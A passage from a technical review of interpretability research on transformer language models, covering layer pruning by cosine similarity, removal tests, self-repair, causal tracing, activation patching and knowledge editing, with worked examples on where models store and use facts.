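Men and colleagues removed layers one at a time and found that removing a layer with a higher cosine score tended to raise perplexity more. For pruning, ranking layers by relative update length worked almost as well as ranking them by cosine score. In the last layer of Llama 2 7B, removing the attention sublayer raised perplexity only from 7.60 to 7.65, while removing the feed-forward sublayer raised it to 12.35. Men and colleagues suggest that this feed-forward sublayer works with the unembedding as part of the final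 classifier.

### From removable layers to stored knowledge

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) removed layers to study where models store knowledge. For a chosen number of layers $n$, they computed the angular distance between the state entering layer $l$ and the state entering layer $l+n$, at the last token of each text. They then removed the $n$ consecutive layers with the smallest average distance. In most models, these were deep layers, but never the very last.

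Accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly level as the researchers removed more layers, then suddenly fell to chance after they had removed about 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. These figures are for models that were retrained slightly on web text, which the researchers call "healing", but the curves without it were similar.

They reason that if a model still answers questions after losing a layer, the weights in that layer are not needed to store the knowledge those questions require. They conclude that shallow layers are probably critical for storing knowledge, or that current training methods make poor use of the deeper ones. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag began to fall as soon as they removed any layers, which they took as initial evidence that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for knowledge. MMLU accuracy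 stayed level even when the model wrote out its reasoning first, so generating many tokens did not explain the difference between MMLU and the other two benchmarks.

A layer may store a fact even if the model can still answer correctly without that layer, because another layer may store the same fact. The sudden drop in accuracy might mean that the model has lost the ability to turn its knowledge into an answer letter, rather than the knowledge itself. MMLU also gives the model four options to choose from, so it doesn't test whether the model could have produced the answer without seeing them.

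The retrained results provide little support for the distance score. Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last, without measuring distances. Before retraining, this quickly reduced accuracy to near chance, so the score did help to choose layers. After retraining, the two methods performed almost equally well.

### An essential layer with a tiny score

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a layer can have a cosine score arbitrarily close to 0 and still be essential to the model. For any set of distinct, labelled inputs and any positive number $\epsilon$, they show how to construct a transformer whose lowest-scoring layer has a cosine score of exactly $\epsilon$. The transformer classifies every input correctly, but removing that layer makes it misclassify all of them.

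They call this an "arbitrarily low cosine similarity score", but they mean that the states before and after the layer point in nearly the same direction.

A simplified version of the proof uses three coordinates. The model outputs class A if the first coordinate is larger than the second, and class B otherwise. Here it is with specific numbers:

| Step | State afterwards | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|
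| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | – |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first coordinate to itself and clears the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

The intact model outputs A. Without layer 2, the first coordinate is still 0 when it reaches layer 3, so layer 3's multiplication leaves it at 0. The final state is (0, 1, 0) and the model outputs B.

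In the construction, layer 3 amplifies the small change made by layer 2, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. The third coordinate of the state does not affect the output, but large changes to it give layers 1 and 3 high scores. This coordinate also makes the state vector so long that layer 2 barely changes its direction. The theorem shows that such a model is possible, but not that training tends to produce one.

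### How often the score misleads

Hinostroza and colleagues therefore compared cosine scores with removal tests in trained versions of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, using ten datasets. They excluded the first two and last two layers, whose importance is obvious, leaving 28 per model. The correlation between a layer's cosine score and the change in accuracy after its removal was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The correlations have the expected negative sign, since removing a higher-scoring layer should reduce accuracy more, but they are weak. The score accounts for about 21% of the variation in Pythia, 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo (the squared correlations).

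They also ranked the 28 layers by each measure. The cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, but even ranking a layer 10th instead of 11th counts as an error. A random ranking would be wrong in 27 of 28 cases, or 96.4%, so exact ranks are a poor test of any score. The researchers classified 53.6% of cases as substantial errors, which is a more informative figure.

Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest example. Its cosine score is very low, yet removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets, and accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge fell to chance level. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this to the snowball effect, but they infer the effect from the loss of accuracy. Comparing the hidden states with and without layer 16 at each later layer would show whether the difference grows.

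Unlike the cosine scores, relevance depended heavily on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of maths problems, but by only about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25%.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the comparison was set up. The cosine scores come from long sequences of examples joined together, but the accuracy scores come from separate examples. On four of the datasets, including MathInstruct and CodeAlpaca, accuracy measured only whether the model predicted the last token of each example, so these results don't show how well it solved the whole problem.

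### The reasoning result revisited

Hinostroza and colleagues repeated Gromov and colleagues' comparison of tasks on Llama 3 8B. When they used the original method, which selects layers by cosine score, accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K again dropped early. They then removed layers one at a time, always choosing the layer whose removal hurt performance on the task's training set least. The model kept over 75% accuracy on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its layers, and its GSM8K accuracy fell very little after it lost two. The early drop in the original study came from using the cosine score to select layers, which picked out the wrong ones, so it doesn't show that these tasks need every layer.

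Part of the improvement came from how the layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues removed a consecutive group of layers, while the new method recalculated relevance after each removal. Recalculating the cosine score after each removal also made the drop on HellaSwag less abrupt. The new method also used labelled examples of the task on which the researchers then tested the model, which gave it another advantage.

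### When the cosine score is good enough

For making models smaller, the cosine score does better than its weak correlations suggest. Averaging Hinostroza and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B over eight multiple-choice benchmarks gives these accuracies (in per cent), compared with 70.0 for the intact model:

| Layers removed | Retrained? | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by cosine score | Chosen at random |
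|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | No | 67.5 | 59.5 | 37.5 |
| 25% | Yes | 73.2 | 72.6 | 62.7 |
| 50% | No | 50.5 | 34.8 | 29.6 |
| 50% | Yes | 60.9 | 53.6 | 46.9 |

The accuracy test was better in every row, but retraining nearly erased its advantage with a quarter of the layers removed. The retrained models could beat the intact one because the researchers trained them on each benchmark. The researchers also used the test set to choose the best stage of training, so the retrained figures are somewhat inflated for all three methods.

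The accuracy test depends heavily on the examples used to choose the layers. The table above used each benchmark's own training set. When the researchers chose one set of layers for all eight benchmarks, the results varied:

| Examples used to choose layers | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| A mixture from all eight benchmarks | 65.0 | 60.1 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 63.2 | about 60 |
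| General web text (C4) | 50.2 | 59.7 |

With web text, the cosine score was the better guide to which layers to remove, by more than nine points. Removing the layers selected by accuracy did not harm web text prediction, but those layers were important for the benchmarks. MMLU accuracy fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A removal test identifies the layers that matter for the examples tested, and the result may not carry over to other tasks.

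The cosine score is also much faster to compute. One run of the intact model gives the scores for all its layers, whereas a removal test needs a separate run for each layer. Removing a quarter of Llama 3 8B took about 9 minutes on average with the cosine score and 4.6 hours with the accuracy test. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of Llama 3 70B with the accuracy test would take 1 to 8.5 days on two high-end GPUs, depending on the dataset.

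### Scores based on the model's output

Some methods compare the model's output with and without a layer, so they don't need correct answers. In *Logits-Based Block Pruning with Affine Transformations for Large Language Models*, Hu, Xu and Zhan (2026) set all but the largest logits to zero, then measured the cosine similarity between the two sets. Unlike ShortGPT's cosine measure, this one compares final outputs, so it includes how removing a layer affects the layers after it.

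They repeatedly removed the layer that changed the logits least and compared the results with ShortGPT's. These are the perplexities of Llama 2 7B on web text, where the intact model scores 7.3:

| Layers removed | ShortGPT | Logit comparison | Logit comparison with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.3 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 30% | 27.9 | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 1,325.6 | 59.5 | 41.2 |

The correction in the last column rescales the output of each layer after a removed one, so that its mean and variance match those in the intact model.

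The full method had a smaller advantage on benchmark tasks. After removing 10% of the layers, average accuracy across nine models and five benchmarks was 65.9% with the full method and 65.7% with ShortGPT. After removing 30%, it was 55.4% with the full method and 54.0% with ShortGPT. In Hinostroza and colleagues' tests, other output-based scores did slightly worse than the ordinary cosine score, with averages of 57.4 to 59.5% when they used each benchmark's training set. Preserving a model's output on one set of texts therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its accuracy on a task.

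### Later layers can compensate

A removal test can also underestimate what a layer contributes, because later layers can compensate for its absence. McGrath and colleagues distinguish a layer's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's update contributes to a token's logit when the rest of the computation stays fixed. The total effect, which a removal test measures, is how much the logit changes when they replace the update and let the later layers recompute theirs.

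Suppose an attention sublayer adds 2 to the logit of "Paris". If that sublayer is removed, a later attention sublayer adds 1.9 instead of its usual 0.5, so the logit falls by only 0.6 rather than 2. McGrath and colleagues found that the direct and total effects disagreed in most layers of their Chinchilla model. After they replaced the output of a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from other attention sublayers that contributed more, and some from the weaker feed-forward suppression already described. They had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be why the model compensates.

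*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the later response was larger than the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

They estimate that the final normalisation may account for around 30% of the compensation. Removing a head usually shortens the final state, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges all the remaining contributions. If the correct token's logit is 15 and the divisor shrinks by 2%, the logit rises by about 0.3. This would offset most of the loss from removing a head that had contributed 0.5, even if no later layer had changed its output.

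The amount of compensation can also differ between models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In Pythia models of different sizes, they removed name-retrieving attention heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up for all of it, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38 logits. In a removal test, these heads would appear unimportant in the small model and important in the large one, although their direct contributions were equal.

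Much of the difference came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name. These heads were much more active in the small model, so there was more suppression to remove when the retrieved signal weakened. The result concerns one simple task, but it is a reason to measure direct effects as well when comparing removal scores across model sizes.

Removing one component at a time can also miss backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight attention heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier work had identified as backups for three others. When the heads were removed one at a time, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time. With the three main heads already removed, it did so 94% of the time.

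Whole layers can depend on each other in the same way. In Mistral 7B, Hinostroza and colleagues found that layer 17 became much more important for MathInstruct after they removed later layers. When they removed all at once the eight layers with the lowest initial relevance, accuracy was 22%. When they recalculated relevance after each removal, they ended up removing a different set of eight, and accuracy was 44%.

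Siddiqui and colleagues use Shapley values to account for this dependence. A layer's Shapley value is its average effect on performance when added to different subsets of the other layers. If either of two layers is enough to keep 10 points of accuracy, each scores 0 when removed alone but has a Shapley value of 5. The choice of performance measure still matters. Pruning by Shapley values based on language-modelling loss produced models with lower loss but much worse MMLU accuracy than pruning by the cosine score.

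### The altered model is a different model

Skipping a layer gives later layers states they never received in training, so a large loss of accuracy may partly come from these unfamiliar inputs. This effect can be large. With half of the layers removed, Hu and colleagues' correction reduced perplexity from 59.5 to 41.2 without restoring any of the removed computation. The catastrophic result of removing the first layer probably has a similar cause. Lad and colleagues describe that layer as an extension of the embedding, without which the rest of the network receives unfamiliar input.

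Setting an update to zero may also give the model a misleading signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make this point about individual neurons that help a model judge statements true or false. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 for a true statement and 4 for the matching false one, so that 5 would favour neither. Setting the neuron to 0 moves it far below 4, which gives the model an exaggerated "false" signal instead of removing the signal.

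Ahmad and colleagues gradually varied such neurons in four models and measured the contributions of later neurons. Between the true and false values, most of these contributions changed linearly. Many already counteracted the first neuron in the intact model, and did so less as its signal weakened. On this account, compensation is always part of how the model ordinarily responds, not a backup that switches on after damage. The experiments covered one true/false task and one circuit in GPT-2 Small, so they don't establish that all compensation works this way. They do show that replacing an update with zero, an average or another text's update can disturb the model by quite different amounts.

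The cancellation between adjacent layers described earlier causes a similar problem. If layer 11 usually reverses part of layer 10's update, removing layer 11 leaves that part in the hidden state. The damage then shows how much the model needs the reversal, which may have little to do with any information layer 11 adds.

### Choosing a check

The best test depends on the question:

| Purpose | Suitable check |
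|---|---|
| Removing up to about a quarter of the layers before retraining | Cosine score, compared with a random choice of layers |
| Shrinking a model for a known task without retraining | Accuracy after each removal, using examples of that task |
| Finding what one prediction depends on | Change in the answer's log-probability, with several kinds of replacement |
| Measuring what a layer itself adds to a token's logit | Direct effect, with later updates and the normalisation scale held fixed |
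| Finding layers that can stand in for each other | Removal in pairs or groups |

When interpreting a model, it is usually better to start by replacing a layer's update with an average than by skipping the layer, because later layers then receive states closer to the ones they normally receive. If skipping the layer harms performance a lot but using the average harms it little, the model relies on something the layer adds to every text. If both harm it a lot, the layer's response to the particular text probably matters, and resampling can help confirm this.

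A layer can matter even if removing it has little effect, so its direct effect is worth measuring too. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that other layers compensate for the removal. If both effects are small, the layer may still matter on other prompts or when another layer is missing.

In all these tests, the examples used to choose layers should be separate from those used to evaluate the result. Hinostroza and colleagues found that their relevance rankings for Llama 3 8B settled after about 500 examples, so about 500 is a reasonable minimum for a similar test.

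## Judging claims about where knowledge is used

If removing a layer makes a model forget that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, it is tempting to conclude that the layer contains the fact. That could mean four different things:

- **Storage:** the layer's weights hold the link between Poland and Warsaw.
- **Writing:** on this prompt, the layer adds information about Warsaw to the residual stream.
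- **Readability:** a researcher can decode "Warsaw" from the state at that layer.
- **Dependence:** the model's answer would change if the layer's update did.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Given "Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The capital of Poland is", an attention head can write "Warsaw" by copying it from the first sentence, even if no weights store the fact. In the Gemma tests described earlier, the name of a state or country was readable where the model gives its answer, but replacing it there made no difference. A model depends on its first layer for almost everything, but that doesn't mean the layer stores capitals.

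Before-and-after scores are most useful for judging whether information can be read from the hidden state and whether the layer wrote it there. If "Warsaw" rises in the ranking across a layer, the lens can decode it better after that layer. The rise is evidence that the layer wrote the information if the layer's update favours "Warsaw" over similar tokens such as "Beijing", and doesn't do so on prompts about other countries. Even if "Warsaw" ranks low, the layer may have written the information and another method may be able to read it, because lenses often miss information that later layers use.

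To show that a model depends on a layer for a fact, a researcher has to intervene, because the scores only describe a normal run. It is hardest to show that the layer stores the fact. The scores compare hidden states, not weights, so the researcher also has to show that the layer supplies the fact when its input doesn't already contain it. Li and colleagues don't show this when they infer from similarity scores that attention weights need no editing, and neither do Gromov and colleagues when they infer from pruning that deep layers store little knowledge.

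### Recall at the subject's tokens

Scores at the last token can miss the layers that retrieve a fact. In "The capital of Poland is", a feed-forward sublayer could look up facts about Poland at the token "Poland", and attention could bring the relevant one to "is" many layers later. The scores at "is" would attribute the answer to attention and omit the lookup.

In 2023, Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the subject, in nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation, such as "capital of", cut it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So the last token seems to receive the relation first and information about the subject later.

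They then projected the hidden state of the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Joe Montana", the high-ranking tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In GPT-2 XL, setting early feed-forward updates at this token to zero, ten layers at a time, reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

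This is good evidence that early feed-forward sublayers add information about the subject before attention moves it, but weaker evidence that they retrieve the particular answer, because the count includes any related word. The researchers also acknowledge that blocking attention can miss information that already reached the last token in lower layers.

A before-and-after comparison should include the subject's last token. If the prompt asks for the capital of Poland, tracking only the ranking of "Warsaw" at that token may be too narrow, because the hidden state can contain much information about Poland before the model has identified the capital.

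### Causal tracing and activation patching

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find which internal states a factual answer depends on. It takes three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save every state and update.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. The probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
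3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and layer they overwrite the state with the clean one. The later layers then compute as usual.

The effect is the rise in the answer's probability from the corrupted run to the restored run. Noise harms some models and facts more than others, so Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, express the effect as a share of the probability lost:

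$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised it to 0.4, that would recover 43% of the lost probability.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. That state contains everything the earlier layers added, so the result shows that the information had reached layer 15 but doesn't identify which layer supplied it.

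Restoring a sublayer's update instead of the whole state narrows down the source of an effect. But a single update usually has little effect, so researchers restore the updates of five or ten neighbouring layers together. An effect plotted at layer 15 may then come from a layer several places away.

Meng and colleagues also restored a clean state while holding the later feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring higher ones worked almost as well as before. Holding attention outputs fixed instead did not have this effect. The answer therefore depends on what middle feed-forward sublayers compute from the subject. But this doesn't show that the weights of these sublayers store the fact, because the sublayers could be processing information that earlier layers supplied.

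Activation patching generalizes this method by copying a state or update from any run into any other. Instead of adding noise, a researcher can copy from a prompt about another subject, so both runs contain states that the model normally produces. The new answer also shows what information the copied state carried. For example, copying the state at "Tower" from an Eiffel Tower prompt into a prompt about the Colosseum made a model say the Colosseum was in Paris.

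The layer that tracing identifies can change with the prompt's wording. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three phrasings and got layers 16, 12 and 20. Two phrasings for the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14, but "Seattle" was among the top ten tokens by layer 3 in both, probably because both prompts ended with "downtown". When the researchers moved that word to the start of the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared early, but tracing still gave layer 14. The early appearance of "Seattle" was therefore probably a word association rather than a recalled fact. These are individual examples, and the traced layers fall in the same broad part of the network.

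### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

If tracing located the weights that hold a fact, we might expect edits to work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the feed-forward sublayers around each layer, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers separately. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. For example, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 achieves 0.7 of a possible 0.8, or about 88%.

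At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in success each factor explained:

| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

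These figures partly reflect ROME's high average scores, which were above 96% in every layer tested except the last and left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held where scores varied more. Across several editing methods and tasks, including erasing and strengthening facts, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

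Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, so an edit to one layer can override what the others supply. They still think causal tracing shows where states carry factual information, but that is a different question from where to intervene. A successful edit shows that a layer's weights can hold a fact, but it doesn't show that they held it before the edit.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, strengthen the case against edits as evidence. They selected the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which seemed to be strong evidence that the selected heads were special. But when the researchers optimized the edits, random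 heads were often just as effective. Of 24 heads tested singly, five worked as well as fine-tuning across the whole model. Truthfulness is a broad behaviour that many components may influence, so the result may be less extreme for a single fact.

Tracing can still be a useful rough guide. Park and Jo compared Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. In all four, tracing pointed to early and middle feed-forward sublayers at the subject's last token. That token was also the best position for editing the diffusion models. The best layers to edit overlapped with the traced ones but did not fully match them, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing them.

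### Answers built by several components

If several components produce an answer together, looking for the one layer that holds the fact may be a mistake. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treated each attention head and feed-forward sublayer as a node in a graph, with an edge wherever one component's output forms part of another's input. To find the connections that matter, they went through the edges one by one, setting each contribution to zero. They permanently removed an edge if this lowered the answer's log-probability by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit.

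In GPT-2 medium, circuits containing less than 10% of the model's graph retained over 70% of its performance. Averaged over 14 kinds of knowledge, these circuits ranked the right answer among the top ten tokens for 73% of the facts used to build them. The full model did so for 98%, and random circuits of the same size never did. The circuits included "relation heads", which attend to words such as "capital of", and "mover heads", which carry information from the subject to the last token. Feed-forward sublayers contributed at many depths.

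The circuit for capital cities was perfect on the capitals used to build it, but both the circuit and the full model scored zero on the held-out capitals, so the test can't show whether one circuit serves capitals in general. The method also measures dependence, and a circuit can depend as much on a component that only carries information as on one that stores it.

Edited models give further evidence that there is more than one route to an answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit "superficial" if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one after a particular prefix. A model edited to name a new US president, for example, may revert when the prompt begins "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" When the prefix was a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, Llama 3 8B returned to that answer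 in 70% of cases edited with PMET and 73% of those edited with AlphaEdit. The researchers built the test from cases that were vulnerable to such prefixes, so these rates don't show how common the problem is among all edits.

To find the cause, the researchers copied states from runs with the prefix into runs without it. Copying the state at the subject's last token mainly affected the answer in early layers. Copying it at the prompt's last token mattered in later layers, where it made the old answer more likely than the new one. Under the logit lens, certain late attention sublayers raised the old answer's probability, while feed-forward sublayers lowered it.

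Xie and colleagues conclude that some late attention heads contain the original knowledge. But the prefixes are about the old answer and can name it outright, so the heads may be copying it from the prompt. Prefixes about a third person would help test this. If the same heads then promoted that person's name, copying would be the better explanation.

An edited fact can also emerge at a different layer from the original. Benz and colleagues used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany. In the original model, "South" became the top-ranked token at layer 42, but after the edit, "Germany" ranked first from layer 24 onward. In this one case, the edit doesn't seem to have simply replaced the old fact where the model normally retrieves it.

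### A transplant test for one capital

A small experiment can separate some of these possibilities. Suppose a model correctly completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" and "The capital of China is" with "Beijing", and that each name is a single token.

1. **Find the rise.** Project the states before and after every sublayer, at both the country's token and the last token. Find the sublayer that most increases the logit of "Warsaw" relative to "Beijing".
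2. **Compare the other country.** On the China prompt, the same sublayer should favour "Beijing". If it favours "Warsaw" there too, the rise has little to do with Poland.
3. **Transplant the update.** Save the sublayer's update from the Poland prompt. Run the China prompt, replace the update at the same layer and position with the saved one, and let the later layers continue.
4. **Run a control fact.** Insert the same saved update into "The official language of China is", which the model normally completes with "Chinese".

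The control matters because a switch from "Beijing" to "Warsaw" has two explanations. The update may carry the answer, or it may carry only the identity of the country, with later layers looking up the capital. In an ideal case, the two prompts would distinguish four possibilities:

| What the update carries | Answer to the capital prompt | Answer to the language prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, Warsaw | Warsaw | Warsaw |
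| The country, Poland | Warsaw | Polish |
| The instruction to name a capital | Beijing | Beijing |
| Nothing that affects either answer | Beijing | Chinese |

A real transplant often shifts the probabilities without changing the answer, so it is better to record the logits of all four words in the table. Inserting an update from an unrelated text shows how much disruption any replacement causes.

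*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports a similar transplant in GPT-2 medium. On a question about Poland's capital, the top token under the logit lens changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw" at the feed-forward sublayer of layer 19. When the researchers inserted that sublayer's update into a run on nonsense text that kept repeating "China", it promoted "Beijing". So the update seemed to make the model name a capital rather than supply the fact about Warsaw, even though the change at layer 19 looks like the moment when the model recalls that fact.

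Adding logits shows how one update can do this for different countries. These numbers are invented and ignore normalisation:

| | China | Beijing | Poland | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State on the China prompt | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Update | −5 | 3 | −5 | 3 |
| State after | 5 | 9 | −2 | 5 |

The update lowers the scores of all countries equally and raises those of all capitals equally. "Beijing" comes out on top because it already scored higher than the other capitals. The same update would make "Warsaw" the leading token in a state where "Poland" scored 10 and "Warsaw" scored 6. In this example, the link between country and capital was already in the state before the sublayer changed the leading token.

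The effect was real but unreliable. Merullo and colleagues had to replace the feed-forward updates in six layers, 18 to 23. Across 248 countries and territories, the capital's typical rank improved from about 10th to 3rd, and the capital ranked first in 21% of cases. In about 37% of cases, the transplant made no meaningful difference. It also worked less well for capitals in GPT-J, and the researchers found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital.

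They also ran a control in which the prompt already stated the answer. "Warsaw" then reached first place without "Poland" ranking first earlier, and removing many feed-forward sublayers did much less harm. In the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, removing 24 of them reduced accuracy by 17% when the model could copy a colour word exactly, but by 73% when it had to capitalise the word first. The researchers found the same tendency for capital cities.

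Applied to the Poland prompt, these are the results that would count for and against each claim:

| Claim | Supporting result | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | "Warsaw" ranks high for Poland but not for China, under more than one lens | It ranks equally high for both countries |
| Writing | The transplanted update raises "Warsaw" on both China prompts | It produces "Beijing", or "Polish" on the language prompt |
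| Dependence | Replacing the update on the Poland prompt makes "Warsaw" less likely | Replacing it changes little, even with likely backups replaced too |
| Storage | The sublayer produces "Warsaw" from an input that identifies Poland but not its capital | Its input already contains "Warsaw", for example because attention copied it from the prompt |

Even a perfect transplant wouldn't show that the sublayer stores the fact, because the update could contain information from earlier layers. A classifier trained on other countries can test whether the capital is already decodable from the sublayer's input, although failing to decode it doesn't prove it's absent. Changing the sublayer's weights provides further evidence if it changes the model's answer about Poland's capital across many phrasings and leaves other facts alone. Given Hase and colleagues' results, the researcher should also try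 the same edit in other layers. If it works equally well there, its success is only weak evidence of where the fact was stored before the edit.

### Layer contributions as measures of knowledge

Some recent methods use a layer's contribution as a measure of how much knowledge the model has applied. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use such measures to decide when a model should say "I don't know". They assume that feed-forward sublayers are the main place where models keep memorised knowledge. One of their measures is the angle between the states before and after each feed-forward sublayer. Another, the "knowledge contribution", has a direct part that compares the update $u$ with the state $h$ before it:

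$$\frac{\max(0,\ \|h+u\|_1 - \|h\|_1)}{\max(0,\ \|h+u\|_1 - \|h\|_1) + \max(0,\ \|h+u\|_1 - \|u\|_1)}$$

Here $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of $x$. The numerator is how much the update increased this sum. If the sum rises from 100 to 110 after an update of size 30, the contribution is 10/(10 + 80), or 0.11. An update of the same size that left the sum at 100 would score 0, even if it replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

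The measures are still useful for predicting errors. Xu and colleagues combined them with the model's own confidence and with how closely its hidden states resembled those from earlier correct answers. On six datasets, their method rated a random correct answer from Gemma 3 4B above a random wrong one 71 to 86% of the time, compared with 53 to 71% for the model's confidence alone. Part of this advantage may come from training on answers labelled right or wrong, which ordinary confidence scores don't need.

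None of this shows that the feed-forward updates contained the relevant facts. The method also beat the alternatives on GSM8K's maths problems, which require much more than recalling a fact, so the measures may reflect the model's confidence in general. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a large contribution may leave the answer unchanged and that the knowledge behind it may be misleading. Testing the method on questions whose answers appear in the prompt would show whether the "knowledge contribution" falls when the model doesn't need to recall anything.

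Predicting an edit's side effects accurately can also be weak evidence of where facts are stored. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) took the hidden state at the last token of each fact's subject and measured the cosine between the states for pairs of facts. Editing one fact tended to disturb the model's output for the other more when the cosine was higher, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.92 across three models and five editing methods. They interpret a high cosine as a sign that the model stores the two facts in similar subspaces. But methods such as ROME change how a feed-forward matrix responds to a particular input, which also changes its response to similar inputs. We would therefore expect the same correlation even if neither fact had been stored in that matrix before the edit.

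Cao and colleagues found that attention in the middle and late layers does most to promote an edited answer, so they adjusted the model's activations in those layers instead of changing its weights. In GPT-2 XL, their method averaged 0.96 on five measures of editing success, compared with 0.62 for ROME. But an earlier method that adjusts only the final layer's state scored 0.93, so most of the gain over ROME probably comes from adjusting activations, not from the choice of layers.
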